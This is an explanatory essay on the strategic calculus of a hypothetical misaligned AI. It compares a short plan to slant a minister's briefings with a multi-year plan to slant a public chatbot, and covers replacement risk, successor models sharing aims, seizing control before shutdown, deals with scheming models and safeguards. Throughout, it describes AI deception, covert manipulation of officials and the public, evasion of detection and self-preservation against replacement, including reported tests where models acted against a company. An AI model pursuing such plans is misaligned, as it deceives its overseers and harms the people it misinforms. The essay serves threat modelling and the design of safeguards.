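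All the inputs in this example are invented. In the concentrated plan, the AI slants a minister's briefings for three months, with a 15% chance of detection each month. In the diffuse plan, it slants a public chatbot's answers for 36 months, with a 2% chance of detection each month.

| | Minister's briefings | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Survives if the developer never replaces the model | 61% | 48% |
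| Survives if the replacement risk is 5% a month | 53% | 8% |
| With that risk, people detect the plan first | 37% | 27% |
| With that risk, the developer replaces the model first | 10% | 66% |

Without replacement, people eventually detect the chatbot plan 52% of the time and the briefing plan 39% of the time. The chatbot plan is much harder to notice in any one month, but it has to go unnoticed for three years. Replacement only slightly reduces the briefing plan's chances but usually ruins the chatbot plan. About two-thirds of the time, the developer ends the chatbot plan without knowing it existed.

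An AI would also have to consider what it could gain, how long it would wait and what it would lose if people caught it. Let *G* be the gain, *S* the chance of survival, *d* the share of its value that a gain keeps for each month of delay, *C* the cost of being caught and *K* the chance of it. The plan is then worth

*G* × *S* × *d*ᵀ − *C* × *K*.

If success is worth 100 points, being caught loses 50 and each month of delay takes away 1%, the briefing plan is worth about 33 points with the 5% replacement risk. The chatbot plan is worth about −8, so the AI would be better off doing nothing than trying it. To match the briefing plan, success with the chatbot would have to be worth almost nine times as much.

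The ranking can reverse if the replacement risk is low enough. The next table leaves out delay and the penalty for being caught, and scores success as 100 points with the minister and 200 with the chatbot.

| Monthly replacement risk | Average time before replacement | Expected gain from briefings | Expected gain from chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No replacement | 61 | 97 |
| 1% | 100 months | 60 | 67 |
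| 2% | 50 months | 58 | 47 |
| 5% | 20 months | 53 | 15 |

The two plans are equal at a monthly risk of about 1.4%, so the chatbot plan is the better choice only if a model stays in service for more than about six years on average.

The model counts an unfinished plan as achieving nothing, which penalizes slow plans. That makes sense if everything depends on a vote in the final month. But if the chatbot gains a thirty-sixth of the total each month and keeps it, it achieves about 35% of the total on average, even with the 5% replacement risk. Some of that would fade as people forgot what they had read. The constant detection risk is also a simplification, since the minister may check less carefully once she trusts the assistant.

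### How long real models stay in service

Developers publish the dates when they stop offering their models to other companies. The lifetimes below are based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI, and run from the date in a version's name to its retirement date.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
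| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

None of these models would have lasted long enough to finish a 36-month plan. An average lifetime of 14 months corresponds to a monthly replacement risk of about 7%, and an average of 20 months corresponds to 5%, so the invented figure is realistic or slightly low.

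The monthly risk of retirement starts low and then rises steeply, rather than staying constant, because Anthropic promises to keep most of its current models available for at least a year. If every model lasted exactly 14 months, a three-month plan that began at launch would face no risk of replacement, while a 36-month plan could not finish.

Retirement may not be permanent. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. An AI that cared about the distant future might count on returning, but it could not influence anyone while it was retired.

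### When successors share an AI's aims

Replacement does less damage to a slow plan if the next model continues it. If each successor has a chance *q* of continuing the plan, the effective replacement risk falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *q*). In the chatbot example, a *q* of 50% raises the plan's chance of survival from 8% to 19%, and a *q* of 90% raises it to 40%.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether models might behave well during training so that they can gain power later. In one of his examples, a hypothetical GPT-6 has an unwanted aim, but its developer controls it too well for it ever to escape. Two years later the developer trains GPT-8, which is able to escape. GPT-6 has a reason to help GPT-8 only if GPT-8 will want something similar.

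That could happen by default, if similar training produces similar aims. Otherwise GPT-6 would have to influence the training of GPT-7, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8, while people monitored both. Carlsmith treats this as a substantial extra assumption. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) also doubts that this would work, because the developer, working openly and with better feedback, had already failed to give the AI the intended aims. Developers can make shared aims less likely by changing major parts of training, such as the data, from one generation to the next.

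### When an AI would wait and when it would hurry

A slow plan is useless to an AI that only cares about the near future. In Carlsmith's example, a model cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but could not escape for at least a year, so it is "not patient enough" to have a reason to prepare an escape. By the same reasoning, it would have no use for a three-year attempt to change public opinion, but might still want to influence a minister's decision next month.

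It is hard to predict how far ahead a model's aims would extend. Training directly rewards results only within a limited period, which Carlsmith calls an *episode*. Aims don't automatically come with a time limit, though, and a model that learns to solve math problems in five minutes might still care whether a problem gets solved after that. During training, a model may also measure time in steps or words rather than days. However, training penalizes a model that neglects the present task for the distant future. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging people to solve the problem within a century, it would get a low score.

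Carlsmith also warns against assuming that every AI would want as much power as possible. Many people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to found a billion-dollar company, because it is costly and will probably fail. An AI that wanted to make just one paperclip would have little reason to give up an easy chance today for a small chance of ruling the world later, but one that wanted to make as many as possible might accept very poor odds.

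The threat of replacement can lead even a patient AI to act quickly. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares an AI that always accepts human control with one that immediately seizes control. In one example, the AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. Accepting control is worth about 50 units. Seizing control ends the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 units, minus any reward lost in the attempt, so the AI gains from seizing control if that loss is less than about 49 units.

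Saklakov assumes the attempt always succeeds, and the result depends heavily on this. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, even an attempt with no other penalty needs about a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile. But if the risk of shutdown is 10% per step, accepting control is worth only about nine units, and an attempt with no other penalty and a 10% chance of success becomes worthwhile. An AI that expects replacement may therefore take a poor chance now, while one with a secure position has more to lose and may wait.

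Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI with no natural lifespan could spend decades gaining trust and subtly influencing policy, until people depended on it too much to resist. This is more plausible for an AI that people can no longer replace. To reach that point, an AI would have to survive a period in which developers retire most models within one to three years, or have successors with the same aims. Even with a 1% risk of replacement each month, a model has only about a 9% chance of lasting 20 years.

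### Waiting and cooperating as alternatives

An AI might choose neither strategy and wait for a better opportunity, but it could be replaced before one came. With a replacement risk of 7% a month, it has a 42% chance of still being in service a year later, so an opportunity a year away would have to be about 2.4 times as good to justify the wait. If it knew that it had exactly 14 months, it could put off a three-month plan until the eleventh month without losing anything. Its developer could then learn little from months of good behavior about what it would do near the end.

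A misaligned AI could also cooperate with people. Redwood Research considers misaligned AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. These AIs can expect more capable models to make them obsolete, and those models may not share their aims. People and such an early AI would therefore share an interest in preventing a later AI from taking over.

Redwood Research suggests that the developer could offer such an AI a deal. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and point out security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The foundation could spend the money as the AI wished, as long as this did no harm. Most of the payment would come later, once people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises.

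In the example above, the briefing plan was worth about 33 points to the AI, so a reliable offer of 40 points would be better than the plan. But if the AI thought the developer had only a one-in-four chance of keeping its promise, the developer would have to offer more than 130. AIs have reason to be suspicious, because researchers often deceive them in safety tests.

Delay is another obstacle, because an AI that strongly prefers immediate rewards gains little from a promise that a foundation will pay it in ten years. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. It also points out that AI progress may be too fast for deals to be useful, because developers may move very quickly from models they can control without a deal to models so powerful that nothing a developer could offer would satisfy them.

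Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. When they offered a deal, which could include a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose, Claude accepted it more than 75% of the time. But the money made no more difference to its behavior than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The result suggests that some models respond to having a cooperative option, but not that payment would win over a model with a serious hidden plan.

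A badly designed deal could also encourage misbehavior. If a developer paid $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme to create evidence it could sell.

### Whether an AI would choose at all

The discussion so far assumes that the AI plans and has stable aims. Anthropic's tests found no consistent hidden goals in Opus 4.6. Training can also produce influence without any plan, as it did when models learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation. One critic argued that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. People could resist in this way even if GPT-4o had no aim of staying in service.

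The survival formula still applies to an unplanned slant, since people may notice it and developers may replace the model. But the threat of retraining can't deter a system that isn't weighing consequences. Regular replacement may not help much either. If a slant comes from training on user approval, the next model will probably acquire it too unless the developer changes the training, so *q* is close to 100%.

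Even an AI that does plan may not have a single set of aims. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that a model may act as if its goals differed across copies, prompts, or times. This would seriously weaken the diffuse strategy. If 60% of a chatbot's copies favored the weak bill and 40% opposed it equally strongly, most of their influence would cancel out, leaving a fifth of what they would have if they all agreed. The concentrated strategy needs only one assistant that behaves consistently for three months.

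Inconsistent aims also complicate deals. Transformer asks whether a promise by one copy would bind the others, which might not know about it. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, but says it is unclear how well this would work.

### How patient language models seem to be

Researchers have tried to measure patience in language models with questions designed for people, such as whether to take a small sum now or a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models discounted future money three to eight times less steeply than people did. In the usual formula, a sum *A* after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, and a larger *k* means less patience. *k* was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. At the human rate, $100 in 100 days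 is worth about $43 today, compared with about $71 at a rate of 0.004.

This is still much less patience than a slow plan would require. At the rate of 0.004, a reward keeps about 74% of its value over three months but only 19% over three years. This calculation is only an illustration, because it extends the formula far beyond the delays in the questionnaire.

The preferences were also unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions they set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and the order of the options strongly affected its answers. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and some smaller Claude models chose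 correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

Other studies disagree about how consistent models are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely followed the curve that describes human discounting, and that larger models fitted it better. But its main analysis excluded models that gave inconsistent answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow the expected pattern.

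It is also unclear whose patience these tests measure. In *EconEvals* (2025), the model chooses on behalf of a user, so the result describes its advice. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model wrote that it had no preference of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. Such explanations can be wrong, but this one is plausible because accounts of these experiments are common in training text.

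None of these tests required a model to give up something it wanted for a plan lasting months, so they can't show which strategy a misaligned AI would prefer. But they suggest that developers may be able to change a model's apparent patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity and increased the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. They could also shift the model toward short-term answers. Stronger adjustments made its writing worse.

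### How safeguards affect slow and hasty plans

A small improvement in detection does much more against a slow plan than a fast one. If the example leaves out replacement, raising the monthly chance of detection by two percentage points cuts the slow chatbot plan's chance of survival from 48% to 23%, but the fast briefing plan's only from 61% to 57%. Regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers could therefore be worthwhile even if each check usually misses the slant.

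Making major decisions take longer helps against a hasty plan. If the minister's department has to spend another three months reviewing a bill, the briefing plan's chance of survival falls from 61% to 38%, assuming the reviewers are as likely to notice a problem in the later months as in the earlier ones. They would need to read the original papers, not just the assistant's summary.

| Safeguard | Effect on a slow plan | Effect on a hasty plan |
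|---|---|---|
| Replacing models regularly | Often ends it before it succeeds | May give the AI a reason to hurry |
| Changing the training between generations | Makes successors less likely to continue it | May also give the AI a reason to hurry |
| Comparing a model's answers over many months | Gives people many chances to detect it | Helps little if the plan ends first |
| Independent review before major decisions | Helps if the plan depends on such a decision | Makes it longer and easier to detect |
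| Retraining or withdrawing a model after detection | Deters an AI that expects to remain in service | Deters less as retirement approaches |
| Offering credible deals | Gives the AI an alternative | Gives the AI an alternative, if payment comes soon |

Replacement is the main reason the chatbot plan fails in the example, but an AI that expects to be replaced also has less reason to wait. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarizes tests from June 2025 in which Anthropic put models in a fictional company and let some of them discover that another AI would replace them. In numerous cases, the models acted against the company. The situations were artificial, but Anthropic lists safety risks among the disadvantages of retiring models.

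The threat of punishment also weakens near the end of a model's service. In the example, the briefing plan is worth 33 points if the AI loses 50 points when caught. If it lost 150, the plan would be worth about −4, and the AI would do better to leave the minister alone. But an AI that is about to be retired may lose almost nothing if caught, which raises the plan's value to about 51. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI usually gives at least six months for its main models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. Customers need this time to switch. A government could use it to move sensitive work to another model first and keep monitoring the old one until it shuts down.

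A predictable retirement policy may discourage slow plans more than an uncertain one. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that a constant, known risk of losing a reward makes its value fall at a constant rate, but distant rewards keep more of their value if the risk is uncertain. For example, a model with a known 5% monthly risk of replacement has a 16% chance of lasting 36 months. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of lasting 36 months is about 36%. A developer that sometimes keeps popular models for many years may therefore make slow plans more attractive, because any model could turn out to be one of those kept.

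Developers could also try to make models less patient. Carlsmith suggests offering a model the chance to give up reward now for more of what it wants later, and training it to refuse. He thinks this could work before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term aims might refuse the offer to hide them, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the training had worked. Shorter horizons would make a three-year plan less attractive, but would not stop a model from slanting tomorrow's briefing. They would also make deals with the model harder, because the developer would have to keep its side of the deal before it could fully check whether the model had done the same.
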